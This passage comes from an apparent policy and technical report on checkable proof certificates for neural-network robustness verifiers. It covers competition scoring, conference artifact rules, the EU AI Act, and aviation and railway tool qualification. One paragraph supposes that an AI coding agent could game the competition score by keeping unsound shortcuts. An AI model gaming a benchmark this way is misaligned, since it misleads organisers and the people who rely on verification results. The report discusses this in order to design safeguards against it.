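An opponent of a requirement can point out that this AI-written verifier did better on the competition's soundness tests than most tools that experts have developed for years. Its unsat answers also look plausible, since it claimed no more of them than α,β-CROWN on any main-track benchmark. A bug that produced many false proofs would probably have pushed its count above α,β-CROWN's on some benchmark, as seems to have happened with NNV on CIFAR-100.

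But vibecheck also makes the usual reasons for trusting a verifier look weaker. People trust established tools partly because their developers understand the code and have maintained it for years. If two people can produce a competitive verifier in two months, there may soon be far more verifiers than anyone has time to examine. Agreement with α,β-CROWN is also weaker evidence when the new tool borrows its methods, and vibecheck uses a version of its slope optimisation. A certificate checker avoids these problems because it checks the verifier's result, regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.

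AI coding tools also make the scoring rules more important. A coding agent can try many changes and keep whichever ones raise the score, so it could easily find an unsound shortcut that no rival can expose. Nothing suggests this happened with vibecheck. If the competition required certificates, this kind of search would be much safer, because an unsound shortcut would lead to rejected certificates instead of points.

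Vibecheck also weakens the objection that certificates take too much programming. Adding a record of splits to an existing verifier should be easier than writing a whole verifier, and developers can now use the tools used to write Vibecheck for much of that work. The checker must be written more carefully because everyone has to trust it, but the field needs only one or two.

### Ways to design a requirement

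The 2025 and 2026 reports end with the same words: "a longer term goal is to require solvers to produce UNSAT proofs." They give no date, format or checker. The organisers could require proofs in several ways, which differ most in how they treat an unsat answer without a certificate.

| Design | Points with a valid certificate | Points without one | An unsupported answer pays if its chance of refutation is below |
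|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 10 | 10 | 1 in 16 |
| Separate track | 10 in either track | 10, main track only | 1 in 16 |
| Bonus of one point | 11 | 10 | 1 in 16 |
| Half points without a certificate | 10 | 5 | 1 in 31 |
| Audit of 1 answer in 16 | 10 | 10, or −150 if audited | Never pays |
| Full requirement | 10 | 0 | Never pays |

A separate track would be the least disruptive way to start, but few teams might enter, as in other fields. Organisers can also give such tracks low priority. After the 2025 CHC-COMP, a competition for constrained Horn clauses (a logical format for program verification problems), the organisers reported that their model validation track was still in preparation. They were also still asking participants how to treat tools that gave wrong results.

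Bonus points would give leading teams a stronger reason to act. Suppose that writing certificates makes a tool lose a share $s$ of its unsat answers to timeouts. A bonus of $b$ points makes up for this if

$$(1-s)(10+b) > 10 .$$

With $b = 1$, a tool gains by writing certificates as long as doing so loses it less than about 9% of its unsat answers. Even this small bonus could decide the competition. If vibecheck alone had earned one extra point for each of its unsat answers in 2026, it would have beaten α,β-CROWN. But answers without certificates would still earn their full 10 points, so guessing would earn as many points as it does now. Halving the points for these answers would discourage guessing somewhat, but it would have little effect on benchmarks where nobody finds counterexamples.

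Random audits would need the least checking. After the competition, the organisers would pick one unsat answer in 16 and ask for a certificate, with the usual loss of 150 points if the tool could not supply a valid one. If a share $q$ of a tool's unsat answers would fail the check, its average points per unsat answer would be

$$10 - 160 \cdot \tfrac{1}{16} \cdot q = 10(1-q),$$

exactly what a full requirement would give it. The organisers would have to check about 825 certificates instead of 13,202, and tools would not need to write certificates during the timed run. But luck would play a larger part. On a benchmark like cGAN, one or two unlucky audits could wipe out an honest tool's whole score because of a rounding problem. The penalty for a failed audit should therefore be smaller on small benchmarks, or the organisers should spread the audits evenly. Audits would also leave most answers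 without a certificate, which is fine for ranking tools but no help to someone who needs to rely on one particular answer.

Requiring certificates for all unsat answers immediately would damage the competition. If unsat answers without certificates had scored nothing in 2026 and no team had been ready to produce certificates, the results would have depended entirely on who had the best attack, and no team would have scored on four of the benchmarks. SuperSimple's basic attack found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN and 998 for NeuralSAT.

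A requirement that starts with a few benchmarks looks much more workable. At least nine in the 2026 main track use only fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks, which existing certificate formats cover best. They account for 1,007 of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 unsat answers, so the rule could initially cover about half of those answers and leave transformers and sigmoid networks for later. But not all nine benchmarks are ready yet, because APTP does not suit ACAS Xu and some of the lattice networks in TLLVerifyBench are far larger than any network in the certificate experiments.

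The competition is phasing in a new input format, VNN-LIB 2.0. In 2026 every main-track benchmark came in both the old and new versions, and tools could use the old one if they didn't support something in the new one. Ready-made parsers in several programming languages made the change easier. The organisers aim to use only the new version in 2027. Certificates are a bigger change, but the competition could phase them in similarly, with a trial year and a free checker, followed by a requirement for certificates on the simplest benchmarks.

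Some of the problems can be fixed without certificates. The organisers could remove or lower the floor, so that hundreds of errors on one benchmark lose a tool more points than two errors on another. They could ask each tool to label its unsat answers as proofs or estimates, which would have separated SobolBox's answers from α,β-CROWN's without anyone checking them. They could also use the known answers for SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench when scoring, an idea that both reports mention. These changes would take little work and make guessing less attractive, but they would not catch a false proof that its developers believe if nobody else has a counterexample for that instance.

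## Certificates for robustness results in published papers

In a competition, one tool's counterexample can expose another tool's false proof. A certified accuracy reported in a paper is not usually tested this way, so readers rely on peer review and, at many conferences, on a committee that examines the paper's artifacts (the software, data and other files behind the results).

### What conferences ask for

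CAV and TACAS, two of the main verification conferences, now have different rules on artifacts. In 2025, acceptance of a tool paper at CAV depended on its artifact, according to CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* for that year. In 2026, CAV made artifacts optional for all papers and stopped considering them in acceptance decisions. TACAS still requires artifacts for tool papers but only encourages them for research papers and case studies (ETAPS's *TACAS 2027*).

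SAIV, the symposium that hosts VNN-COMP, asks for less. Its *2nd CfP* (2026) encourages authors to make the data for experimental papers available. Competition entrants can also publish short tool papers in SAIV's proceedings. For these, VNN-COMP (2026) requires a link to the project and the precise version of the tool, and recommends a permanent archive copy. FMCAD, which published the first paper on Marabou's certificates, doesn't require artifacts either, though its *Call for Artifacts* says a good one can improve reviewers' opinion of the paper.

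Many papers on certified accuracy appear at machine learning conferences. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to fill in a checklist and encourages them to upload code, in a file of up to 100 megabytes. One question in NeurIPS's *PaperInformation / PaperChecklist* is whether the authors have included complete proofs of all theoretical results. A certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 images amounts to 6,604 theorems, one per image, but authors report it among their experiments, where the usual standard is that somebody else could repeat the run. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* publishes papers that repeat other people's work, and authors can present some of them at NeurIPS. Even for these papers, NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing the code but does not require it.

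None of these venues requires certificates for unsat answers, but some would already accept them. FM's *Call for Artifact Evaluation* counts log files and machine-checkable proofs as artifacts, and SPIN's *Artifact Evaluation* and the 2024 TACAS rules also include such proofs. USENIX Security, a large security conference, offers a precedent for mandatory checks. Its *Submission instructions* for 2026 require a check that every accepted paper's artifacts are available, though tests of whether they work remain optional.

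### Rerunning a tool and checking its answer

Artifact committees award badges. At ETAPS, the group of conferences that includes TACAS, "Functional" means that the files are complete and documented and that the software runs. "Reproduced" means that other people obtained the paper's main results using the authors' files, and "Replicated" means that they did so without them. An ordinary artifact review can't lead to "Replicated", because the committee works with the authors' files.

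Rerunning the verifier to check a certified accuracy catches typing errors, missing files and results that depend on a lucky run, but not a bug that gives the same wrong answer every time. A reviewer who reran α,β-CROWN on a network that triggered the average-pooling bug would have reproduced the false proofs, and the paper would have received its badge. Using a second verifier would be a better test, although NeuralSAT would have had the same bug.

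Checking certificates also uses the authors' files, so under these definitions it would count towards "Reproduced" at most. But the checker doesn't rerun the verifier, and could reject the false proofs. A separate badge for checked certificates would show readers this difference.

### 6,604 certificates

The network with 66.04% certified accuracy is one of six in a table by Ladner and colleagues. The whole table would need 25,257 certificates. The estimates below cover only this network's 6,604 certificates and depend heavily on the certificate format.

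The estimate for APTP certificates, which list only the splits, uses 230 leaves per image (the average for the best version of α,β-CROWN in Duong and colleagues' tests), 8 bytes per leaf and 100 seconds of checking. The estimate for Farkas vectors uses the minimised certificates that Isac and colleagues measured on a handwritten-digit network with 1,750 ReLUs. Each certificate has about 11,550 vectors of about 3,500 numbers and takes 365 seconds to check, and each image needs nine certificates, one for every wrong class.

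| | Splits only | Farkas vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Size per image | 2 kilobytes | 2.9 gigabytes |
| Size for 6,604 images | 12 megabytes | 19 terabytes |
| Checking time per image | 100 seconds (assumed) | 55 minutes |
| Checking time for 6,604 images, one at a time | 8 days | 251 days |

The first column would fit easily into a NeurIPS upload. The second would be a serious burden for any archive, though leaving out the zeros could shrink it a lot.

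The weakest part of the estimate is that both columns come from much smaller networks. The usual version of this seven-layer design has roughly 230,000 ReLUs. If the vectors grew in proportion, 19 terabytes would become about 2.5 petabytes. The list of splits doesn't grow with the network this way, but Gurobi might not finish checking it. The averages also don't show the hard cases. If 1% of the images needed a million leaves each, the splits alone would take another 530 megabytes.

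This may take less work, however, because researchers train such networks so that simple bounds often suffice. An image that needs no splits has a certificate with a single leaf, which a checker could verify quickly by recomputing the bounds itself.

Eight days of checking is also modest compared with the original experiment. α,β-CROWN spent about 183 hours on 658 images that timed out after 1,000 seconds each and added nothing to the certified accuracy. Checking 6,604 certificates at 100 seconds each would take about as long.

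Some certificates would fail. If they were confirmed at the same rates as leading verifiers' proofs were by APTPchecker, the 66.04% would fall to between 61.9% and 65.6%. A paper could report both the figure the verifier proved and the figure the checker confirmed.

### Samples, hashes and certificates on request

A journal doesn't have to check everything. CAV advises authors whose experiments run for days to offer a representative subset that takes about eight hours on a laptop. At 100 seconds each, eight hours is enough for 288 certificates. Suppose the committee picks 288 of the 6,604 images at random and every certificate passes. If a share $f$ of all the certificates were bad, the chance of this would be about $(1-f)^{288}$, and

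$$(1-f)^{288} = 0.05 \quad \text{gives} \quad f \approx 1.03\% .$$

So with 95% confidence at most about 68 certificates are bad, and the certified accuracy is at least 65.4%.

That is precise enough for many comparisons. In the same table, a wide network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, has 2,835 proved images, and a narrower one has 2,781. A clean sample of 288 would limit the wide network's bad certificates to about 30, fewer than its lead of 54. In practice a few certificates would probably fail because of time limits or rounding. The authors should have a chance to repair them, and the committee should count any they can't repair as failures.

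The committee has to choose the images itself, after the authors have fixed their claims. A hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, helps with this because any change to the file changes the hash. CAV already asks for a SHA-256 hash of each artifact, and TACAS recommends hashes where authors can't get a permanent identifier for their files. Hashes of all 6,604 certificates would take up about 211 kilobytes, but it is more important to hash the network and the list of proved images. Once these are fixed, a valid certificate proves the claim no matter when the authors produce it. A hash of a certificate shows only that the file hasn't changed, not that the certificate is valid.

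Supplying certificates only on request would take the least storage, but it depends on authors answering years later, when they may have changed jobs or lost the files. It would work better if authors archived the network and the splits from the start, so that anyone could rebuild the longer evidence without their help.

Whichever rule a conference chose, authors would need to know it before running their experiments. CAV leaves ten days between acceptance and the artifact deadline, which is very little time to add proof recording to a verifier and prove 6,604 claims again.

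### What a reader can check in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces no proof tree, and its evidence takes up much less space than one. For each image, authors could report the noise strength, the predicted class, the number of noisy copies and how many of them were assigned that class. Anyone could then repeat the statistical calculation. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree and the allowed error probability is 0.001, the lower confidence limit on $p$ is about 0.989. With $\sigma = 0.5$ this gives a radius of about 1.145, slightly less than the 1.16 given by $p = 0.99$.

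A reviewer has to run the network to check the counts. The reviewer can generate the same noise from the published random seed, though a different graphics processor may change a few borderline votes. Fresh noise is a better test and doesn't have to take much computation. About 990 of 1,000 new copies should agree, give or take three or so, and if only 950 do, something is wrong with the claim. Publishing the seed also discourages authors from trying many seeds and reporting the best result, which would make the stated error probability meaningless. Authors should therefore fix the seed in advance.

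Even if the run has no faults, an error probability of 0.001 per image means that, on average, up to ten of 10,000 guarantees could be wrong. Papers should state whether their results account for this.

None of these checks would reveal a flaw that Voráček and Hein (2023) documented in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*. They showed that the guarantee can fail because computers round the noisy inputs. In their example, the standard method certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point that has an adversarial example at distance 0.8. The counts and the calculation in that example are correct, and the error comes from applying a theorem about real numbers to a program that uses floating-point numbers. They also produced false guarantees for CIFAR-10. Their corrected method is about as fast and gave very similar results on the image classifiers they tested, so earlier figures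 for ordinary networks may well be close to right.

The best-documented flaws in deductive verifiers are the pooling bug and Marabou's false proofs on vision transformers. When someone finds such a bug, a journal that holds certificates for its old papers can run a checker on them to see which results pass. Without certificates, someone has to rerun the experiments with a repaired verifier, which is possible only if the networks are still available.

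### How mathematics handles proofs that nobody can read

Mathematicians have published results with far larger certificates than these. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek used SAT solvers to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes in DRAT format. The three mathematicians published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild it. Like publishing the splits and leaving the rest to the checker, this makes the file smaller but checking it takes more work.

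The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, has a policy on computer-assisted proofs. Its editors issued it after referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, and could not fully verify the computer calculations. Referees check the human part of such a paper in the usual way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they look at what the authors have done to prevent errors, such as controlling rounding, and the authors supply their code and output. This resembles artifact evaluation more than a certificate requirement, because the policy doesn't demand a machine-checked proof, though Hales and a large team later produced one for the Kepler conjecture.

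AI has made the question more urgent. In 2026, AI companies released some AI-written proofs along with versions for the proof checker Lean. A reader who trusts Lean only has to check that the formal statement means what it should. The companies did this voluntarily and had good reason to, since experts would otherwise have needed a long time to decide whether to believe the proofs.

The comparison has limits. A famous theorem justifies months of work by many people, but hardly anyone cares about the result for any single test image. But a verifier can produce its certificate as it runs, while mathematicians usually have to translate an argument into Lean as a separate step.

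### Reviewers' time and the networks that would disappear

Practice at POPL, a conference on programming languages, suggests that requiring certificates need not add to the workload of reviewers, who are already short of time. POPL accepts machine-checked proofs as artifacts but not proofs on paper, because its committee lacks the time and expertise to review those. For certificates, a reviewer would run the checker overnight and concentrate on whether the network, the images and the radius match the paper. ETAPS's *ESOP, FoSSaCS and iFS Artifact Evaluation* refers authors to separate guidelines for submitting and reviewing proof artifacts, which committees could build on. Certificates would save reviewers work only if the field agreed on one or two checkers, because otherwise reviewers would have to examine each paper's checker too.

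The more serious objection is that a strict rule requiring certificates for publication would push researchers further towards small networks, which are easier to certify, and away from transformers or image classifiers with tens of millions of parameters. Research already leans this way because large networks are hard to verify at all. The rule would also be unfair to researchers who use designs such as LipNeXt, whose guarantee comes from limits built into the network, not from a search that could be recorded. A checker would have to confirm that the weights respect those limits, and then compare two scores for each image.

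Conferences can avoid most of this harm by requiring a label instead of a certificate. Each certified accuracy would be labeled with the share of images for which an independent program had checked the proofs. A paper about a large transformer could then be published with 0% checked, but there would be a strong reason to check more of the proofs in a paper whose main claim is a half-point improvement on CIFAR-10.

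## Certificates in regulation and safety-critical industry

When a manufacturer seeks approval for a product that contains a neural network, someone has to decide how much evidence of robustness is enough. The EU's new AI rules leave this almost entirely open. Aircraft and railway standards are more useful because they deal with software tools whose mistakes could hide a dangerous fault, although the standards were not written with neural networks in mind.

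### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification. Annex I lists product laws, and an AI safety component in a product covered by those laws, such as a medical device, can also count as high-risk.

Article 15, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may use backups or fail-safe plans to do so. Adversarial examples, the inputs that verifiers search for, come under cybersecurity, and providers must take measures against them "where appropriate". The article does not mention formal proof, verifiers or checkable certificates. It sets no radius or method of measurement,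 and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A robustness claim fits them awkwardly because a proof that no input change within some radius alters the answer covers both sensor noise and attacks. A manufacturer could therefore offer the same proof under both robustness and cybersecurity.

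Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it, partly because the supporting standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

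Article 15 will not apply directly to many of the products where verification would matter most. Only a few of the Act's articles cover products in Section B of Annex I, which include aircraft, trains and cars. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". The European Union moved machinery to Section B in 2026, but the Commission must add requirements for machinery that reflect the Act's, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay under Article 15, although the Commission can limit some requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

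### The missing robustness standard

In practice, harmonised standards will determine much of what "appropriate" means. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards, and the Commission reviews them and, if satisfied, publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, publication creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat a provider who follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements it covers. Providers may choose another route, but they must then show that they meet the requirements. A sentence about certificates in the robustness standard could therefore have a large effect without being a legal mandate.

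That standard is still at an early stage. A non-binding robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers readers to the draft prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, however, Part 2 was about transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's government. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as a new Part 5, both with a starting date of 4 August 2026. Drafters have just under 16 months from that date until Article 15 first applies.

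Two related standards are further along. The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. Its abstract, in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry, covers adversarial examples in nearly the same words as Article 15. According to Digital Policy Alert, the quality management standard EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, but it concerns how a provider runs its organisation.

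The drafters may also have less chance than usual to correct mistakes. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip the formal vote if the enquiry, the round of comments, goes well. The drafters then can't address the comments until the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary. A badly worded certificate requirement could therefore take effect even if commenters had already pointed out its faults.

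### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers

An international standard on formal methods for neural networks already exists. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) guides developers in selecting, applying and managing these methods. It covers networks from piecewise-linear ones to transformers, and its examples of verification methods include CROWN, from which α,β-CROWN developed.

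Some of the standard's clauses would suit certificates well. For a classifier, its "stability criterion" is essentially a robustness claim. Developers who use one must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect. A checker needs these definitions too, because it can only confirm a precisely stated claim. If developers compare two networks, the task, inputs and objective must be the same for both.

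Under the standard, a formal analysis can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. But the standard's clauses on robustness properties contain nothing about certificates or checking the proof with a second program, and no heading in its table of contents concerns errors in the tools. A developer could follow those clauses and still use a verifier with the average-pooling bug.

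ISO and IEC also accept evidence other than proof. The introduction to their standard describes formal methods as a complement to other methods, and they are drafting a third part on statistical methods.

### EASA and ForMuLA

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in examining formal methods for machine learning. Its concept paper, now in its second issue, sets objectives for machine learning applications that assist people or work alongside them. In the ForMuLA project, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could help meet those objectives.

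According to EASA's summary of the April 2023 report, formal methods can assess a network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaves as intended. The partners demonstrated this on a network that estimates how much longer the mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not immediately endanger a flight. The summary warns that the tools need to scale better, recommends no specific tool and does not mention certificates.

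Cofer (2023), presenting the project for Collins, made the stronger claim that the project proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for key objectives and that EASA validated this. If so, a verifier's output would be part of the case for approving an aircraft system, so it matters whether anyone checks it.

EASA's follow-up project, MLEAP, would have been a good place to try certificates. EASA lists three use cases for the project: transcribing air traffic control speech, inspecting equipment from images, and drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu. Researchers have measured Marabou's certificates most thoroughly on networks based on ACAS Xu. EASA plans to use MLEAP's findings in its rulemaking on AI.

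The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies more on individual applications, and works out with each applicant what evidence a new technology needs. A manufacturer could therefore propose certificates for one product without waiting for a general rule.

### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, contains the principle that fits certificates best. Under this standard, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011, a manufacturer must qualify any tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required step, unless the tool's output is verified. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable for a particular use. A companion document, DO-330, describes how to do this, and another, DO-333, covers formal methods. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* confirms that tools used to produce evidence under DO-333 generally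 need qualification.

The work needed to qualify a tool depends on what a mistake in the tool could do and how much harm a failure of the aircraft software could cause. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. Tool qualification levels (TQLs) run from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
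|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Automates a verification step and also justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Automates a verification step, so it could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural network verifier can miss an error in the network but cannot introduce one. If its results only replace the robustness checks it automates, it needs tool qualification level 5 (TQL-5). If the manufacturer also uses the results to justify omitting a safeguard, such as a monitor that watches the network's outputs in flight, the verifier needs TQL-4 for software at level A or B.

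TQL-5 is not very demanding. The manufacturer specifies what the tool must do in its project and tests whether it does, without needing the source code or the developer's records. This is an argument against using certificates, since a manufacturer might find it easier to qualify α,β-CROWN directly.

But tests of this kind are poor at exposing false proofs, as Zhou and colleagues found when they deliberately broke two verifiers. DO-333 also requires a justification that the method is sound. Such a justification would not have exposed the average-pooling bug, because bound propagation is a sound method and the mistake was in the code. A verifier could therefore meet the TQL-5 requirements and still give false proofs for the one network that matters to the manufacturer.

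### Qualifying the checker instead

NASA took up this problem because formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification, and the FAA encouraged the work. The resulting report, by Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, examines existing tools and the obstacles to qualifying them. It also investigates a way around the obstacles, in which a model checker writes a proof certificate, an independent tool checks it, and the manufacturer qualifies only the checking tool. (A model checker explores the states that a system can reach. The slides *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* use the mode logic of an aircraft's flight guidance system as an example.)

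For a neural network, the procedure could go as follows:

1. The manufacturer fixes the network file and the list of robustness claims.
2. An unqualified verifier tries to prove the claims and writes a certificate for every unsat answer. It can be any version of any tool, on any hardware.
3. The checker reads the network file, the claim and the certificate, and accepts or rejects.
4. If it accepts, the manufacturer cites the checker's result as evidence. The checker has verified the verifier's output, so the reason for qualifying the verifier disappears.
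5. If it rejects, the claim counts as unproved. The manufacturer can repair the certificate, try another verifier or rely on other evidence.

Nobody verifies the checker's output, so the manufacturer has to qualify the checker at the same level the verifier would have needed. This takes less work because the checker is smaller and changes less often. Verifiers change from one competition to the next, and a manufacturer that had qualified one would have to reconsider the qualification with every update. With a qualified checker, it could switch to a better verifier without having to qualify that verifier.

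The saving is smaller for a checker such as APTPchecker, because the manufacturer would have to qualify Gurobi along with it. At TQL-5, the manufacturer could test Gurobi from the outside. At TQL-4, it would also need information about how Gurobi was developed, which normally only the vendor has. A checker that only multiplies, adds and compares avoids this problem, so the choice between the two certificate formats matters more in aviation than in a competition.

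### Evidence for the checker itself

The manufacturer would first specify which layers and file formats the checker supports, which machine it runs on and exactly what "accept" means. The most important requirement is that the checker is sound.

The tests should focus on bad certificates, such as those with missing cases, altered Farkas vectors or limits that belong to a different network. SoundnessBench would also be useful for this. The manufacturer would also need an argument that rounding cannot turn a rejection into an acceptance, and records that identify the exact version of the checker used.

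The Imandra checker's soundness theorem would be stronger evidence than any test. An assessor could still ask whether Imandra itself can be trusted, since a bug in Imandra might hide an error in the checker. One reasonable answer is to also run a second checker from a different team, so that a false claim gets through only if both checkers fail. This is already possible for Marabou's certificates, which also have a C++ checker. The Imandra checker is slow, but this hardly matters when the manufacturer only has to check the final product.

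NASA also commissioned a second, more practical study, in which researchers assessed soundness problems in three categories of formal methods tools and simulated the DO-330 qualification of two tool sets, one of them the static analyser CodeHawk. NASA published the results to help applicants and authorities. The developers of the neural network checkers described earlier do not report a similar exercise. Simulating qualification for those checkers would be a good next step, because it would show how much work a manufacturer saves.

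### Railway tools and interlocking

Railway software standards sort tools by a similar logic. EN 50128, from 2011, has three classes, and its 2023 successor, EN 50716, keeps them.

| Class | What the tool can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output cannot affect the finished software | Text editor |
| T2 | It can fail to reveal a fault but cannot create one | Test tool or verifier |
| T3 | Its output can end up in the finished software | Compiler |

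The supplier of a T2 or T3 tool must identify how the tool's output could be wrong and what the supplier has done to prevent or handle such failures. For a T3 tool, the supplier also needs evidence that the output is correct or that failures in it will be detected. A neural network verifier would belong in T2, and a certificate checker would be an obvious way to handle the verifier's failures.

The closest working precedent is railway interlocking, the system that stops signals and points from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. Its logic is a set of true-or-false conditions, such as "signal 2 may turn green only if signal 1 is red". To verify it, an engineer can use a SAT solver to search for a situation in which both signals are green. As with a robustness claim, the safe result is unsat, meaning that no such situation exists, and a false unsat could leave a possible collision undetected.

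One line on a slide in Biere's 2022 talk describes checking the proofs of actual solver runs as mandatory in certain industrial applications. It gives railway interlocking as the only example and does not identify an operator, supplier or rule. Under the railway tool classes, suppliers choose how to deal with tool failures, so the obligation may well come from customers' contracts or safety assessors rather than legislation. The slide is decent evidence that proof checking can work in a safety-critical industry, though it gives little reason to think any legislator has required it.

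Interlocking is also an easier case. The values are true or false, so there is no rounding, and formally verified checkers for SAT proofs already exist. Engineers can prove the property the railway needs, that conflicting signals are never green together, whereas a robustness claim covers only inputs close to one chosen input. If interlocking logic proves hard to verify, engineers can rewrite the part that causes the difficulty. With a neural network, they would usually have to retrain it, perhaps losing accuracy.

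### What a legal mandate would gain

If a law required manufacturers of certain products to prove robustness and supply certificates for the proofs, the clearest benefit would come after an accident. Investigators could run the checker on the archived network and certificates without needing the verifier's vendor, licence or original hardware. Checking certificates for the 140 ACAS Xu queries that Isac and colleagues' most thorough version solved would take about 20 minutes at their average of 8.2 seconds each, though the harder ones would take longer than average.

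Certificates would also limit the damage from a newly discovered bug in a verifier, since an authority could recheck old approvals. Manufacturers would depend less on vendors because they would not have to trust the verifier that produced a proof.

Certificates might also make assessors' work easier. The European Union now has a list of codes that assessment bodies use to declare what they are competent to assess. It includes codes for AI that processes text, images or structured data, but none for formal verification of neural networks. With a certificate, an assessment body could run a checker without employing people who understand branch and bound, though it would still need someone who can judge whether the claim is worth proving.

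### What a legal mandate would risk

A mandate could lock in a certificate format before it is mature. Twelve years passed between the 2011 edition of EN 50128 and its replacement. In the same period, the SAT Competition changed its accepted proof formats more than once, and a law that prescribed the 2013 formats would have excluded the symmetry breaking used by later winners. Neural network certificates are at an earlier stage than SAT proofs were in 2013. Legislators could reduce this risk by specifying what a checker must guarantee and leaving the format open, much as DO-178C sets conditions for tools without naming any.

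It is harder to stop manufacturers from choosing properties because they are easy to prove. In one example in ISO/IEC 24029-2, a network should still recognise a car after its image is rotated by up to 5 degrees. Rotation can change individual pixels a great deal, so a proof for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel does not cover it. However, existing certificates mostly concern small per-pixel changes, and a mandate would steer effort towards those. Any mandate would also have to require accuracy, because a network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable and trivial to certify.

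*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) gives a more general reason for caution, arguing that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates. The EU's request for AI standards accordingly recognises that providers need a range of technical options. A single certificate requirement for all high-risk systems would conflict with this. For an AI system that screens job applications, it isn't clear what a small change in the max-norm would mean.

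The requirement would also exclude some products for reasons that have little to do with safety. A manufacturer might replace an accurate transformer with a less accurate ReLU network because only the ReLU network can be certified. The manufacturer can give the verifier more time and memory than an academic experiment would, but it can't schedule a product launch around proofs that may never finish.

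People could mistake a robustness certificate for approval of the whole system, because the AI Act already uses "certificate" for the document that an assessment body issues when a system conforms to the rules. A robustness certificate covers only one claim about one network file. It leaves out the sensors and the rest of the software, among other things. A legal text would do better to call it a "checkable proof".

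### Guidance, or a rule about relying on verifiers

Regulators could instead issue guidance that accepts certificates as one form of evidence. Aviation already treats formal methods this way, since DO-333 allows manufacturers to replace some tests with formal analysis but does not require it. Collins Aerospace (2019) likewise told its engineers that formal methods could eliminate some testing but not all of it. Guidance is also easier to revise than law, and AESIA already plans periodic updates to its guide.

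Manufacturers may ignore guidance, just as most SAT solver developers did not produce proofs when they were optional. A manufacturer has more reason to provide a certificate if it then doesn't have to qualify the verifier, but at TQL-5 this avoids only a modest amount of work. Regulators could reduce the work further by asking for less testing when a qualified checker has accepted the proofs.

Regulators could also choose an option between guidance and a mandate. Nobody would have to prove robustness, but a manufacturer that relied on a verifier's unsat answer would have to either qualify the verifier or supply a certificate that a qualified checker accepts. This would extend the logic of DO-178C to other products.

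| Manufacturer's evidence | Legal mandate | Guidance | Rule about reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and failed attacks only | Not enough | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Unsat answers from an unqualified verifier | Not enough | Acceptable, perhaps with less weight | Not enough |
| Unsat answers from a qualified verifier | Not enough | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Unsat answers with checked certificates | Acceptable | Acceptable, may replace some tests | Acceptable |

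The rule about reliance looks like the best of these for now. It would stop manufacturers from relying on unsupported unsat answers without excluding networks that nobody can verify yet, and it does not depend on a particular format. It could go in Part 5 of the European robustness standard, where it would apply only to providers who choose formal verification.

The rule gives manufacturers a perverse incentive to avoid it by never running a verifier and submitting only the results of failed attacks, which are weaker evidence. The standard would therefore have to make testing alone less attractive, for example by requiring larger safety margins or a backup system from manufacturers who have no proof.

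## What a checked certificate leaves unproved

When a sound checker accepts a certificate, the robustness claim is true of the mathematical function defined in one file, over the region of inputs defined in another. The safety of a product containing the network also depends on how a machine computes the function, which file it loads, what the region represents and how often the product's inputs fall inside it. A mistake in any of these can make the product dangerous even though the certificate is valid.

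### The deployed network rounds

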